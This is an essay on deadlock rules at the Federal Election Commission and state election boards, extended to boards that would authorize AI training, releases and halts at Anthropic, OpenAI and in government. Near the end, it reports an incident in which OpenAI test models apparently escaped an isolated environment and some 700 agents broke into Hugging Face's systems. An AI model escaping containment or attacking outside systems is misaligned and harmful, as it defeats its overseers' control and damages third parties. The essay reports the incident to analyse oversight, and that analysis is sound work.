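The best-known plan was part of the For the People Act, an elections bill that passed the House in 2019 and 2021 but not the Senate. Campaign Legal Center's *Three Big Ways the For the People Act Would Fix the FEC* explains that the commission would have had five members, with no more than two from the same party. Opening an investigation would have taken three votes, so neither party could have opened one alone.

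A full commission today can act only if two members in the middle agree, usually one from each party, whereas the fifth member of the proposed board would single-handedly settle every dispute between the parties.

Supporters believed the plan would prevent one-party control as well as resolve deadlock. Declaration for American Democracy (2021), a coalition of advocacy groups, argued that the commission would still need a vote from outside any one party to act. Potter and Ravel (2021), a Republican and a Democrat who had each chaired the commission, endorsed the plan in a letter to the leaders of Congress.

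Sponsors from both parties introduced it again as a separate bill in February 2024. In their announcement, *Kilmer Introduces Bipartisan, Bicameral Legislation to Fix America's Election Watchdog* (Office of Rep. Derek Kilmer, 2024), they claimed that "unresolved cases" had risen from 4.2% in 2006 to nearly 40% in 2016. These appear to be Ravel's figures for cases with at least one tied vote, many of which the commissioners did resolve.

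The main objection is that the fifth member might be independent only in name. Smith (2019), in *Analysis of H.R. 1 (Part Two)*, noted that Senator Bernie Sanders, who nearly won the Democratic presidential nomination in 2016, is formally an independent. Smith also cited a Pew Research Center finding that about two-thirds of self-described independents reliably support one of the two main parties. A president could easily find an independent who shared the administration's views.

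The Senate's separate version of the bill, the *Restoring Integrity to America's Elections Act*, includes a definition of party affiliation meant to prevent this. It covers anyone who has been a party's registered voter, employee, consultant, donor, officer or attorney. That would have excluded many obvious partisans, but not somebody who shares a party's views and has never worked for it or given it money. An advisory panel would have recommended nominees, but the president could have ignored its advice.

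Smith also found a weakness in the bill's quorum rule, which required a majority of the serving members and at least three. If a president left the other party's two seats empty, three members would remain, and the two from the president's party could outvote the third. This now seems more plausible, since Trump nominated only Republicans to the FEC in 2026.

Smith also objected that the winner of the 2020 election would have appointed all five members and secured a majority until at least 2027. Joe Biden won, so Trump would have returned to office in 2025 with a Biden majority on the commission. But that majority might not have lasted, because Trump fired Ellen Weintraub within weeks, and fixed terms seem to offer less protection since *Trump v. Slaughter*.

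### What five seats do at the Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has five seats, and one party may hold up to three. The president chooses its chair, and control normally passes to the president's party after an election. The FTC can therefore act when the parties disagree. In April 2024 its three Democrats outvoted two Republicans to ban most noncompete agreements, which stop workers from joining a competitor. A court blocked the rule, and in September 2025, under Republican control, the FTC stopped defending it.

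An FEC that worked this way could bring cases that now tie, but it might also drop them after the next presidential election. Campaigns could predict enforcement for four years at a time. The For the People Act would cap each party at two members, a stricter limit than the FTC's, so the president's party would need one more vote for a majority. How much that protects the other party depends on how the fifth member votes.

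The two agencies also differ in whether they can function with empty seats. By August 2026 the FTC had only two members, according to *GOP senator moves to alter two-member FTC with quorum bill* (Weingarten, 2026). The FEC also had two and could not open any investigations. The FTC could keep working because the law sets no minimum number of commissioners for the FTC to make policy. Even one commissioner could make policy, according to the *Federal Trade Commission Governance Reform Act* (Office of Sen. Curtis, 2026).

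Senator John Curtis, a Republican, proposed requiring three commissioners for FTC rules and general policy, but not for individual enforcement cases. The requirement would begin on January 20, 2029, when the next president takes office. The FTC's design avoids paralysis, but it lets whoever remains act for the whole agency. The FEC's four-vote rule prevents this, but it can leave the agency unable to act.

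### A chair who breaks ties

Congress could instead keep six seats and give the chair a second vote after a tie. The one-year chairmanship customarily alternates between the parties, so control of the commission would alternate too.

When the commissioners tied in June 2024 on the Georgia complaint about $5 million in hidden donations, the chair was Sean Cooksey, who had voted against investigating. A second, tie-breaking vote from Cooksey would have stopped the case. Seven months later the chair was Weintraub, who had voted to investigate. If chairs could break ties, complainants would have good reason to time their complaints, and a case that one chair opened would often reach its next vote under a chair from the other party.

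Most congressional plans have proposed a stronger, longer-serving chair rather than an annual casting vote. Roll Call's *FEC Reform Would Enshrine Partisanship* (2003) criticized a proposal for a three-person agency with one Republican, one Democrat and a powerful chair serving ten years, predicting that the agency would become "a pawn for the controlling political party." According to the Congressional Research Service, a 2015 bill proposed five seats and a chair with greater enforcement powers.

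Under the For the People Act, the president would have chosen the chair, who could have issued subpoenas, prepared the budget, and hired or fired the staff director without the other commissioners' agreement. Smith called this position a "speech czar." The label is loaded, but Smith makes a good point about the staff director. The director oversees the offices that audit campaigns and check their reports, so a partisan chair could influence which campaigns those offices examined without holding a vote.

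The strong chair's powers would do little to resolve ties, since a five-member board with no empty seats rarely ties. They were meant to make the agency faster and easier to manage. Congress could create a five-member commission without giving its chair these powers.

### Investigating unless a majority objects

Another option is to change the default outcome of a deadlock without changing the makeup of the commission. Under the For the People Act, the general counsel's recommendation would take effect after 30 days unless a majority of commissioners overruled it.

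In December 2024 Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, proposed this change without the five-seat plan. Her bill, the U.S. Senate's *Campaign Finance Transparency Act* (2024), would work as follows:

1. The general counsel decides whether there is reason to believe that somebody broke the law, and whether to investigate or dismiss.
2. The decision takes effect after 30 days unless a majority of the serving commissioners overrules it.
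3. During an investigation, the general counsel gives 15 days' notice before issuing a subpoena, and a majority can forbid it.
4. The general counsel then decides whether there is probable cause. The respondent can reply, and a majority again has 30 days to overrule the decision.

A tie would therefore uphold the staff's view, whichever side that favored. The Georgia case would have gone forward, because only three commissioners opposed an investigation. In cases closed in fiscal years 2023 and 2024, the commission did not approve 35 staff recommendations to investigate. Those would also have gone forward unless a majority objected, though Dara Lindenbaum would probably have joined the Republicans to stop some of them.

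The bill would also have helped while the commission lacked a quorum. A majority of two commissioners is two, so the general counsel could have opened investigations after April 2025 unless both remaining members objected.

But the bill would not let the staff punish anyone. The commission would still need four votes to file a lawsuit, so a respondent could refuse to settle and count on one bloc to stop the suit. The investigation would at least establish what had happened.

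The burden would fall on respondents who did nothing wrong, since they could be investigated without anyone from their own party agreeing that the case was worth opening. Smith added that commissioners could avoid responsibility for unpopular investigations by not voting. Commissioners have also distrusted the staff. In a 2013 dispute over the staff's powers, Donald McGahn complained that staff members sometimes saw the commission as "an obstacle to be overcome."

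The general counsel would become much more powerful, so the parties would fight even harder over the appointment than they do now. After the general counsel resigned in July 2013, the job stayed vacant for more than two years, reportedly because the commissioners could not agree on how to fill it. Klobuchar's bill would give the general counsel's powers to the office's most senior lawyer during a vacancy. That would keep cases moving, but a bloc that liked the substitute could refuse to approve anyone else.

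New York has tried a milder version. Its State Board of Elections has four commissioners, two from each main party, and needs three votes to act. In 2013 a state anticorruption commission criticized the board for investigating too little. A 2014 law created an enforcement counsel, whom the governor appoints with the legislature's approval. The counsel can start investigations, and the law also let the counsel vote when the commissioners tied on whether to refer a suspected crime to prosecutors.

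This gave the casting vote to somebody outside the two blocs, but it did not take politics out of enforcement. A report by the first counsel, Risa Sugarman, led prosecutors to examine fundraising by the team of New York City's mayor, Bill de Blasio. They brought no charges. De Blasio's side called the report political, and Governor Andrew Cuomo, a rival of the mayor, had appointed Sugarman. The board was evenly split, but in 2018 commissioners from both parties voted for rules that gave them more control over Sugarman's subpoenas.

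### Members without a party

Wisconsin tried removing the parties from its elections board. Prosecutors had charged lawmakers from both parties with running campaign operations out of their Capitol offices, according to WUWM's *Gov. Walker Eliminates GAB, Revises Campaign Finance Laws* (2015). Sinclair (2015) notes in *Wisconsin Government Accountability Board* that the state's Elections Board had also made partisan rulings. With support from both parties, the legislature merged the elections and ethics boards into a Government Accountability Board, which began work in 2008.

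Wisconsin's Government Accountability Board had six members, all former judges. Like the FEC, it had an even number of members and needed four votes for a majority, but the judges did not represent two parties. The Associated Press article *Madison matters nonpartisan elections board in final days* described it as the only nonpartisan board of its kind in the country.

The board lasted eight years. It took part in a secret investigation of Republican Governor Scott Walker's campaign in the 2012 recall election, which he had won. The state supreme court stopped the investigation in July 2015. Republican leaders argued that the board should never have taken part and had made some poor changes to ballots, WUWM (2016) reported. The Republican-led legislature voted to abolish the board, and Walker signed the bill in December 2015.

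The court's decision gave the Republicans a real grievance, but abolishing the whole board went much further than correcting one investigation. Neither party in the legislature had a stake in keeping the judges. An enforcement agency without partisan members can lose its support as soon as it investigates whoever is in power.

On June 30, 2016, two evenly split six-member commissions, one for elections and one for ethics, replaced the board. The Badger Herald reported that Representative Janel Brandtjen, a Republican, said the arrangement would ensure equal judgment for both sides, while Democrats predicted deadlock.

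Wisconsin's elections commission tied only five times in its first four years, according to Wisconsin Watch's *Wisconsin Elections Commission gridlock frustrates voters, officials* (2020). From the start of 2020, it tied at least 19 times in 28 meetings. Most of those ties came after Robert Spindell, a Republican, joined the commission, though that year also brought a pandemic and a close presidential election. The commission's structure had stayed the same, as the FEC's had when its ties jumped in 2008.

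These ties were mostly about running elections. The ethics commission handles campaign finance, so its record would make a closer comparison with the FEC.

A June 2023 deadlock on Wisconsin's elections commission showed how members can use a default outcome on purpose. The three Republicans voted to reappoint the commission's administrator, Meagan Wolfe, which would have sent her to the Republican-led state senate for confirmation. The Democrats expected the senate to reject her, so they abstained. The motion failed for lack of a fourth vote, and Wolfe stayed in the job, as WPR's *Future of Wisconsin's top election official unclear after deadlocked commission vote* reported. The state supreme court ruled in 2025 that she could remain.

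### An even split offers no protection from lawmakers

New Jersey's experience suggests that an evenly split board is not much safer than one made up of judges. The state's Election Law Enforcement Commission has four seats, and no party can hold more than two, so neither party has a majority when every seat is filled. In early 2023 the commission brought complaints against political committees on both sides.

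That spring the legislature passed a law that let Governor Phil Murphy replace all the commissioners without the state senate's approval. It also cut the time limit for enforcement from ten years to two and applied the shorter limit to existing cases. The three serving commissioners resigned in protest, and the commission had no members until June.

The commission had pursued cases despite its even split, but the split could not protect it from a governor and legislature who wanted a different commission. Congress similarly ended the FEC's random audits in the 1970s without changing any seats.

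| Body | Seats | Votes needed | If they are not reached | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEC | Six, at most three per party | Four for its main powers | No action | Ties became common after 2007, and it lost its quorum in 2025 |
| Federal Trade Commission | Five, at most three per party | A majority of those voting | No action | Control normally follows the presidency; it had two members by August 2026 |
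| New York State Board of Elections | Four, two per main party | Three | No action, but the enforcement counsel can break some ties | A 2014 law created the counsel, and the board later restricted her |
| Wisconsin Government Accountability Board | Six former judges | Four | No action | The legislature abolished it after it investigated the governor's campaign |
| Wisconsin Elections Commission | Six, three per party | Four | No action, so existing officials stay | It had few ties until 2020, then many |
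| New Jersey Election Law Enforcement Commission | Four, at most two per party | Three, with all seats filled | No action | A 2023 law let the governor replace its members |

### Stronger private suits

Congress could also leave the commission as it is and make it easier for complainants to go to court. Under Klobuchar's bill, judges would decide for themselves whether a dismissal was lawful. If the possible penalty was more than $50,000, they would disregard any claim of prosecutorial discretion, so a bloc of commissioners could no longer avoid review of a large case by citing the commission's limited resources.

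The bill would make complainants wait a year, instead of 120 days, before suing over inaction. Other changes would favor them, including a limit of ten years after a violation to file a complaint. Respondents would gain less from delay, because the limit would depend on when the complaint was filed rather than when the case ended.

Smith attacked similar provisions in the For the People Act as "heads I win, tails you lose," because courts would defer to the commission's reading of the law when it found a violation but not when it cleared the respondent. The objection was reasonable in 2019, but it has been much weaker since *Loper Bright* ended that kind of deference in 2024.

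A bigger concern is that political opponents with money for lawyers could bring the cases. The commission cannot act against a respondent on the opposing party's votes alone, but a private plaintiff faces no such limit. Respondents would have to pay for a defense even if they won. Private suits are also slow, as the one against the National Rifle Association shows.

### The bills of 2025 and 2026

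The 2024 bill for a five-member commission and Klobuchar's bill both lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. Klobuchar's does not seem to have been reintroduced, and no bill to change the commission's seats or its four-vote rule appears to have advanced since then.

A Republican bill from May 2026 has the same name as Klobuchar's. As introduced, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Campaign Finance Transparency Act* (2026) would tighten checks on online donations and require campaigns to itemize even small ones, but not change how commissioners vote. A committee sent an amended version to the full House on July 13, 2026, according to the U.S. House of Representatives.

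Two Democratic bills also seem to leave the commission's structure alone. The U.S. Senate's *Protecting Our Democracy Act* (2025) deals mainly with presidential power and foreign interference in elections. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Drain the Swamp Act* (2026) covers subjects from stock trading by members of Congress to undisclosed political money, but has no section on redesigning the FEC. Even Issue One, which welcomed the expected return of the quorum in December 2026, asked Congress for stronger disclosure rules rather than a different commission.

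Supporters of an odd-numbered board have reason for caution, because a president who has fired a Democratic commissioner and nominated only Republicans would choose its first members.

### What the evidence can settle

The FTC's record supports the view that an odd-numbered board can act when the parties disagree, but also that it can act for one party. Supporters of a five-member FEC emphasize the ability to act because they think the agency's inaction has made important rules unenforceable. Opponents emphasize the risk of partisan action because the FEC regulates the president's rivals, which the FTC usually does not. Nobody has tested a five-member board with at most two members per party on federal campaign finance, so there is no direct evidence of how often the fifth member would side with the president.

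There are too few state comparisons, and the boards' jobs differ too much, to show how the number of seats affects the number of ties. Still, an even split does not always produce deadlock, since Wisconsin's elections commission seldom tied at first. Nonpartisan membership does not guarantee that an agency is safe from politics either. Wisconsin abolished its board of judges after the board investigated the governor's campaign.

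Changing the default at the first vote looks like the best of these repairs for someone who wants more investigations but does not want either party to control penalties. A tie at that stage now prevents anyone from learning the facts. With the new default, the commission would still need four votes to sue. The change's success would depend on a general counsel whom both parties trusted, and the commissioners have already found it hard to agree on one. Someone who thinks an unjustified investigation is itself a serious punishment would have good reason to keep the present rule.

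## What does the record imply for boards that would authorize high-stakes AI decisions?

The FEC has dealt with artificial intelligence only in minor ways, as when its members tied in 2023 on a petition about AI-generated campaign ads. Companies and lawmakers have since been working out who should decide what the most powerful AI systems may do. If they give that decision to a group, they need a rule for what happens when its members disagree.

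The four decisions that matter most are whether a developer may start a large training run (the long computation that produces a new AI model), whether it may release a finished model, whether a government may use a model in military, intelligence or police work, and whether to halt a system that is already running. Inaction on any of the first three keeps a new system out of use, but inaction on the fourth leaves the existing system running.

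None of the bodies that now make high-stakes AI decisions appears to publish its votes, so predictions of how they would behave in a deadlock rely on inference from their rules and the FEC's experience.

### Who decides now

In the United States, AI companies mostly make high-stakes decisions about AI themselves. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) noted that the federal government had recently overturned its only binding rule specifically on developing the most advanced AI. That rule had required companies to share safety test results.

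Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a public purpose alongside investors' interests. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed in October before selling shares to the public, describes how two groups share control. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects and removes most of the directors. The seven co-founders jointly hold 50.1% of the votes on other matters, including the election of the remaining directors.

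Anthropic's board has seven seats. The trust fills four, and the founders have enough votes to fill the other three, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese news report on the filing. If the founders cannot form a majority among themselves, their shares vote in proportion to ordinary shareholders' votes. This is a proper deadlock rule because it settles in advance who decides when the founders cannot. At the FEC, a similar failure to agree would have stopped the decision.

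The board also had a rule for its own ties. As of early October, the chief executive could break one if he was a director and had no conflict of interest, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. loops expected the company to amend its charter again before its stock market debut, which The Irish Times covered in November in *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026), so the rule may have changed.

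Much less is known about how the trust votes. In 2023, Anthropic described it as a body of five trustees who choose their own successors. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* that four were serving in October 2026. The fifth had left in August to become an Anthropic executive. According to loops, the trust agreement was not public in early October, so outsiders could not tell how many trustees had to agree to remove a director.

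Accounts also differ on the trust's power over particular decisions. Kahn says the trustees advise the company's leaders on major decisions. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, reports that the trust can block important decisions under undisclosed rules. loops found that the company must warn the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model, and presumed that the trust could then act through its directors. A veto would stop a release the same day, but a trust that has to act through directors might need to replace some of them first.

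OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, is also a public benefit corporation controlled by a nonprofit. In November 2025, the nonprofit board's Safety and Security Committee had four members, including its chair, Zico Kolter, according to Fortune (2025). Under conditions announced by Delaware's attorney general, the committee can require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models," even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release (reprinted in WGMD's *DE Attorney General Kathy Jennings Completes Review of OpenAI Recapitalization*).

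Kolter has testified that the committee twice formally requested a delay and that its questions held up other releases. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that opposed OpenAI's restructuring, quoted this testimony and called it encouraging, but pointed out that OpenAI has not published the document that defines the committee's authority.

With four members, the committee can split two to two, and the public descriptions do not make clear what would happen then. Not For Private Gain describes an "approval right," and if a release needs the committee's approval, a tie stops it. The Delaware conditions describe a power to require a halt, and if the committee has to vote to use that power, a tie lets the release go ahead. Kolter told Fortune that the committee can "request delays," which might be a weaker power than either.

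Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, which had two members in October 2026, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report on KSL. A committee of two ties whenever its members disagree, so its usefulness in a dispute depends on whether the full board then takes up the decision.

In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), which would have the secretary of energy, rather than a board, run an evaluation program for advanced AI. Readers of the bill disagree about how much power this gives the secretary. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) reports that developers could not deploy a model until it met safety criteria. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) finds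 that the bill gives no power to regulate AI systems and only requires developers to give the department information, with a penalty for refusing. MIRI Technical Governance Team's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), which welcomes the bill, also describes it as a disclosure requirement.

If the narrower reading is right, the secretary could not keep a dangerous model off the market once its developer had supplied the required information. A single official cannot deadlock, but can act without agreement from anyone in the other party. The Senate bill was still a proposal in February 2026.

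Proposals for government use of AI have focused on spreading control. *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report from the research organization Forethought, warns that a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize power. It recommends that AI projects give several parties access to their best systems and that governments buy AI for critical purposes from more than one independent provider. These recommendations concern access, and a government would still have to decide how many of those parties must consent to a particular use.

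| Body | Members | Who chooses them | Votes needed | If members split evenly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's board | Seven seats, one vacant in October 2026 | The trust fills four, and the founders can fill three | Simple majority | The chief executive broke ties, at least until the share sale |
| Anthropic's trust | Five seats, one vacant in October 2026 | The serving trustees | Not public in early October 2026 | Not public in early October 2026 |
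| Anthropic's co-founders, voting their special share | Seven | Fixed at the start | A majority of them | Their shares follow the ordinary shareholders |
| OpenAI's safety committee | Four in November 2025 | Drawn from the nonprofit's board | Not public | Not public |
| Senate evaluation bill | One official, the secretary of energy | The president, with the Senate's consent | None | Cannot happen |

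Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's committee, the two bodies whose main job is to guard a safety mission, are the ones without a public voting rule. Either may have a good rule in private, but developers, investors and the public cannot tell whether a divided vote would stop a model or release it.

### Permission and prohibition

Suppose Congress created an AI board modeled on the FEC, with two blocs of three members. Each bloc has an independent 50% chance of objecting to any new system, so the two blocs disagree half the time, as in the earlier model of the FEC.

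If the law requires four votes to permit a system, the system goes ahead only when neither bloc objects, which is 25% of the time. If the law instead requires four votes to stop a system, the system goes ahead unless both blocs object, which is 75% of the time. The members, their opinions and the four-vote threshold are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from ties, which block the system under the first law and allow it under the second.

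More generally, if each bloc objects with probability *q*, a system goes ahead with probability (1 − *q*)² when the board must vote to permit it and 1 − *q*² when the board must vote to prohibit it. The difference, 2*q*(1 − *q*), is the probability of a tie.

| Chance that each bloc objects | Goes ahead if four votes are needed to permit it | Goes ahead if four votes are needed to stop it | Ties |
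|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81% | 99% | 18% |
| 50% | 25% | 75% | 50% |
| 90% | 1% | 19% | 18% |

A "four-vote rule for AI" could mean either a very cautious board or a very permissive one. The FEC's enforcement resembles the permissive version, because campaigns may act without asking the commission first.

The same board could also be cautious at first and permissive later. Suppose it needs four votes to approve a system and four to withdraw the approval. A bloc of three can keep a new system off the market, but once the system is in use, three members alarmed by new evidence can't stop it. This is backward for a technology whose risks may become clear only after release.

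Congress could avoid this by making approvals expire. If a license lasted a year and renewal took four votes, a tie after bad news would let the license lapse. But a hospital or a bank could then lose a system it relied on because of a dispute that had little to do with that system.

A rule that requires permission also needs a penalty that can be imposed without the board's agreement. After the FEC's tie on joint fundraising, lawyers expected campaigns to go ahead anyway, and an AI developer could make the same calculation. If three members voted to approve its model, those three would hardly vote to fine it for releasing the model after a tie. Prosecutors or courts would need the power to enforce the ban on unapproved releases without a board vote.

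### One seat can decide

After 2022, one Democrat's willingness to vote with three Republicans was enough to produce a majority on the FEC. Anthropic's board could similarly come to depend on one person.

The founders can fill three of the seven seats on Anthropic's board, and the trust can fill three others without the company's consent. The seventh seat, also the trust's, belongs to a "designated" director. If the trust nominates someone for that seat, or removes its holder without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and send the question to a vote of the company's employees, according to 凤凰网. Daniela Amodei, a co-founder and the company's president, sits on that committee (KSL). Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

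If the founders' three directors disagreed with the trust's three, the designated director would decide. Employees would therefore have a say over the seat that matters most in the kind of dispute the trust exists for. That might be a sensible compromise, since employees know the technology and many joined because of the company's mission. But they presumably also own shares, and the trust's designers took care that trustees would not.

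This is an inference from the rules. Directors do not have to vote with whoever chose them, and FEC commissioners did not always do so, especially before 2008. But a company that wants a dependable check on itself should worry at least as much about how it fills the deciding seat as about how many seats the trust controls.

### Empty seats

Vacancies have already affected these bodies. Jay Kreps, a director elected by Anthropic's trust, resigned in May 2026. According to loops, the trust had not replaced him by early October. The board still had an empty seat late that month.

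With all seven seats filled, the trust's directors could outvote the others four to three. With Kreps's seat empty, the same disagreement would produce a three-to-three tie, which the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break under the rule then in force. He was one of the three directors the trust had not chosen, so a single vacancy could make the trust's directors lose a vote they would otherwise have won. Nothing suggests that the directors ever split this way, and the trust could have removed the risk by filling the seat. But the trust's own fifth seat was also empty, so its four remaining trustees could divide evenly over whom to appoint.

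The attorneys general of Delaware and California got OpenAI to promise that, within a year of its October 2025 restructuring, at least two of the nonprofit's directors would not also sit on the company's board (Delaware News, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). By September 2026, according to Not For Private Gain, Kolter was the only director who sat on just the nonprofit's board, so all the others were supervising a company they also helped direct.

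When a government board needs a fixed number of votes, the effect of an empty seat depends on what happens if the vote falls short. Suppose members decide independently and each has an even chance of objecting.

| Members serving | Goes ahead if four votes are needed to permit it | Goes ahead if four votes are needed to stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Six | 34% | 66% |
| Five | 19% | 81% |
| Four | 6% | 94% |
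| Three | 0% | 100% |

A president who wanted to leave AI companies alone could disable the second kind of board by not nominating anyone. A president who wanted to halt AI development, or to punish the industry, could disable the first kind the same way. Fixed terms might not prevent this, because *Trump v. Slaughter* has made it easier for presidents to create vacancies. Lowering the threshold when seats are vacant would keep a board working, but would also let two or three people make decisions Congress meant for six.

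The law could specify what happens when a board lacks a quorum. For example, existing approvals could continue for six months while new requests wait. No such rule would suit everybody, but Congress would at least have chosen it, whereas the FEC's default protects respondents whenever the president and the Senate leave too many seats empty for a quorum.

### What frustrated members and developers do

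FEC commissioners who could not win a vote withheld other votes in the hope of sending cases to court. Members of an AI board who kept losing votes would probably also look for other ways to use their power. They might resign publicly, hold up the budget or refuse to approve unrelated systems.

OpenAI has been through a more drastic version of this. In November 2023 its directors fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. Fortune (2026) reported on a paper about corporate "guardians," people a company appoints to protect its mission. The paper argued that OpenAI's directors had damaged the cause they meant to protect, because Altman stayed while the directors and leading researchers most concerned about safety left. It also expressed doubt that OpenAI's present structure constrains the company's leaders any more than the old one did.

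It is hard to know how safe OpenAI would have been if the directors had done nothing. Still, the episode shows the weakness of a board whose only strong power is to fire somebody. The FEC's Democrats had more modest tools, which let them prolong a dispute without losing their seats.

Developers can also bypass a board that votes only on releases by using a powerful model internally. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped an isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 700 AI agents took part in the attack, according to Not For Private Gain. OpenAI had not released the models involved, so a vote on their release would have come too late to prevent the attack.

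Formally, the committee has authority over both the development and the release of models. Not For Private Gain, however, could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about earlier failures to contain the models. The group also found no public evidence that the committee, whose members all work part time, has its own staff. When FEC commissioners tie, they have at least received a report from the agency's lawyers. If a committee hears about problems only from the company it supervises, and only when the company thinks they are worth mentioning, some problems may never come to a vote.

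### Who could challenge a tie in court

Courts would probably treat an AI board whose ties block a model's release differently from one whose ties allow it. A developer blocked by a tie would have an obvious injury and plenty of money for lawyers. Anyone suing over a tie that let a release go ahead would have to show that the board's inaction had harmed them, perhaps before the model had done anything.

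People challenging a deadlock would also face the *Heckler* presumption against reviewing an agency's refusal to act, which has shielded some tied FEC votes from review even though Congress let complainants sue. An AI law that did not mention review would give the public even weaker grounds for seeking it. To avoid repeating the FEC's litigation, Congress would have to specify whether a tie counts as a decision, who must explain it and who may challenge it.

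Company boards are harder to challenge in court than the FEC. Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation protects directors from angry investors when they put safety ahead of profit, according to 凤凰网. But it gives outsiders no obvious way to sue directors for failing to stop a model. OpenAI made its promises to two attorneys general, who are the most likely to enforce them. OpenAI must also give Delaware's attorney general advance notice of significant changes to its governance, according to Delaware News.

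### Where the comparison is weak

The FEC polices politicians, and those politicians' leaders help choose its members. A federal board that licensed AI companies would not have quite the same conflict of interest, though the companies would lobby over appointments. The comparison fits better when the government itself uses the AI. If a president appointed the board that decided whether the president's own military or police could use an AI system, the government would be choosing its own supervisors.

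Other checks on such uses are weak. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* notes that contracts often forbid AI companies from retaining data about what their government customers do, and that legislatures often lack access. As AI replaces officials, fewer people remain who might refuse an unlawful order.

Party balance may be the wrong kind of balance for an AI board. Hawley and Blumenthal, who come from different parties, wrote their bill together while the White House was warning that regulation could hamper innovation and competition with China, according to Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* (2025). A board of three Republicans and three Democrats might agree on most systems, and the party cap would not prevent all six members from favoring rapid development or all six from opposing it.

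If members' views on AI did not follow party lines, they would vote more like the six independent members in the table above and tie less often. I would not count on this lasting, though I am arguing only by analogy with the FEC. Its ties were rare for three decades under the same rules, until party leaders began choosing members with firmer views. Leaders would have similar reasons to choose members they could rely on once AI decisions affected elections, jobs or military power.

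Time is the biggest difference between the FEC's cases and high-stakes AI decisions. The FEC's commissioners first voted on the Georgia complaint 16 months after receiving it. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity to a particular test on June 27, 2026, but advised that stopping it "was not required." On July 4 the agents crashed an internal server. The company patched it and resumed its tests on July 7. Under the FEC's timetable, a complaint filed on June 27 would still have been waiting for the respondent's reply when the tests resumed.

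A board cannot handle an emergency like that with its usual vote. One person would need the power to halt a system immediately, with the board voting afterward. The tie rule would then determine how long the halt lasts. If the halt continued until four members voted to lift it, one bloc could prolong it indefinitely. If it expired after ten days unless four members voted to extend it, one bloc could end it by withholding its votes. A halt that never expires gives too much power to whoever can order it, but ten days may not be long enough to find out what went wrong.

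The FEC also deals with respondents accused of breaking the law, whereas a developer waiting for a license hasn't been accused of anything. Delay may cost the developer a great deal of money, but the presumption of innocence has little bearing on whether a new system is safe.

### When a tie should block a system

Whether a tie should block an AI system depends on how harmful each possible mistake is and how likely it is. Suppose that permitting a dangerous system does harm *H*, that blocking a safe one does harm *D*, and that a share *p* of the systems on which the board ties are dangerous. Blocking them all is better on average when *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*D*, which is the same as *p* being greater than *D* / (*D* + *H*). If the two mistakes are equally harmful, a tie should block only when more than half of these systems are dangerous. If permitting a dangerous system is 99 times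 as harmful as blocking a safe one, a tie should block when more than 1% of them are dangerous.

The case for treating a blocked authorization as a safeguard is that some harms from AI might be impossible to undo, whereas the board can approve a delayed system next month. Bradley Smith's defense of ties at the FEC has the same form, since it holds that wrongly opening a case can do more harm than wrongly dropping one. The two arguments support opposite results because the harms are different. Somebody could consistently want the FEC to investigate after a tie and an AI board to withhold permission after one.

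Requiring consent from both blocs would also make it harder for a small group to misuse a powerful system. This matters especially for a single government-backed project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do most of what people can. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* points out that the project's governing board would probably have the final say over how the AI behaves, including when its written principles were unclear. A bloc that controlled the board would control the AI. But if the board tied, the AI would keep acting on its earlier training unless somebody had written a default for such cases.

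The calculation assumes that blocking a system prevents the harm, and the main objection is that it often would not. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a rival releases something equally dangerous anyway. Blocking then prevents only a tenth of the expected harm. With the harm still 99 times the cost of delay, the threshold rises from 1% to about 9%. (A rival's release would also reduce what the public loses when the board blocks a safe system, though not what the blocked developer loses.)

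AI companies take competition of this kind seriously. As Mowshowitz reads the share filing, Anthropic will not slow down on its own, thinks any slowdown has to cover the whole industry, and claims it will fall behind unless it uses AI to build better AI. Slowing a single company might therefore leave the decision to competitors with weaker safeguards, or to the company's own investors once they lost patience. A national board would face the same problem with developers abroad.

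Forethought wants governments to buy AI from several independent providers, so that no single one can secretly control critical systems. But this would also make any one provider's refusal less effective. If one company's board refused to let the military use its model for some purpose, the military could ask another company.

I find the case for blocking strongest when the government wants to use AI for surveillance or force. A public board could apply the same rule to every supplier, so an agency refused by one could not turn to another, and the harm might include losing the institutions that would correct it. The case is weakest for an ordinary commercial release by one company whose rivals are only weeks behind, because a tie that blocks the release would mostly make that company lose customers.
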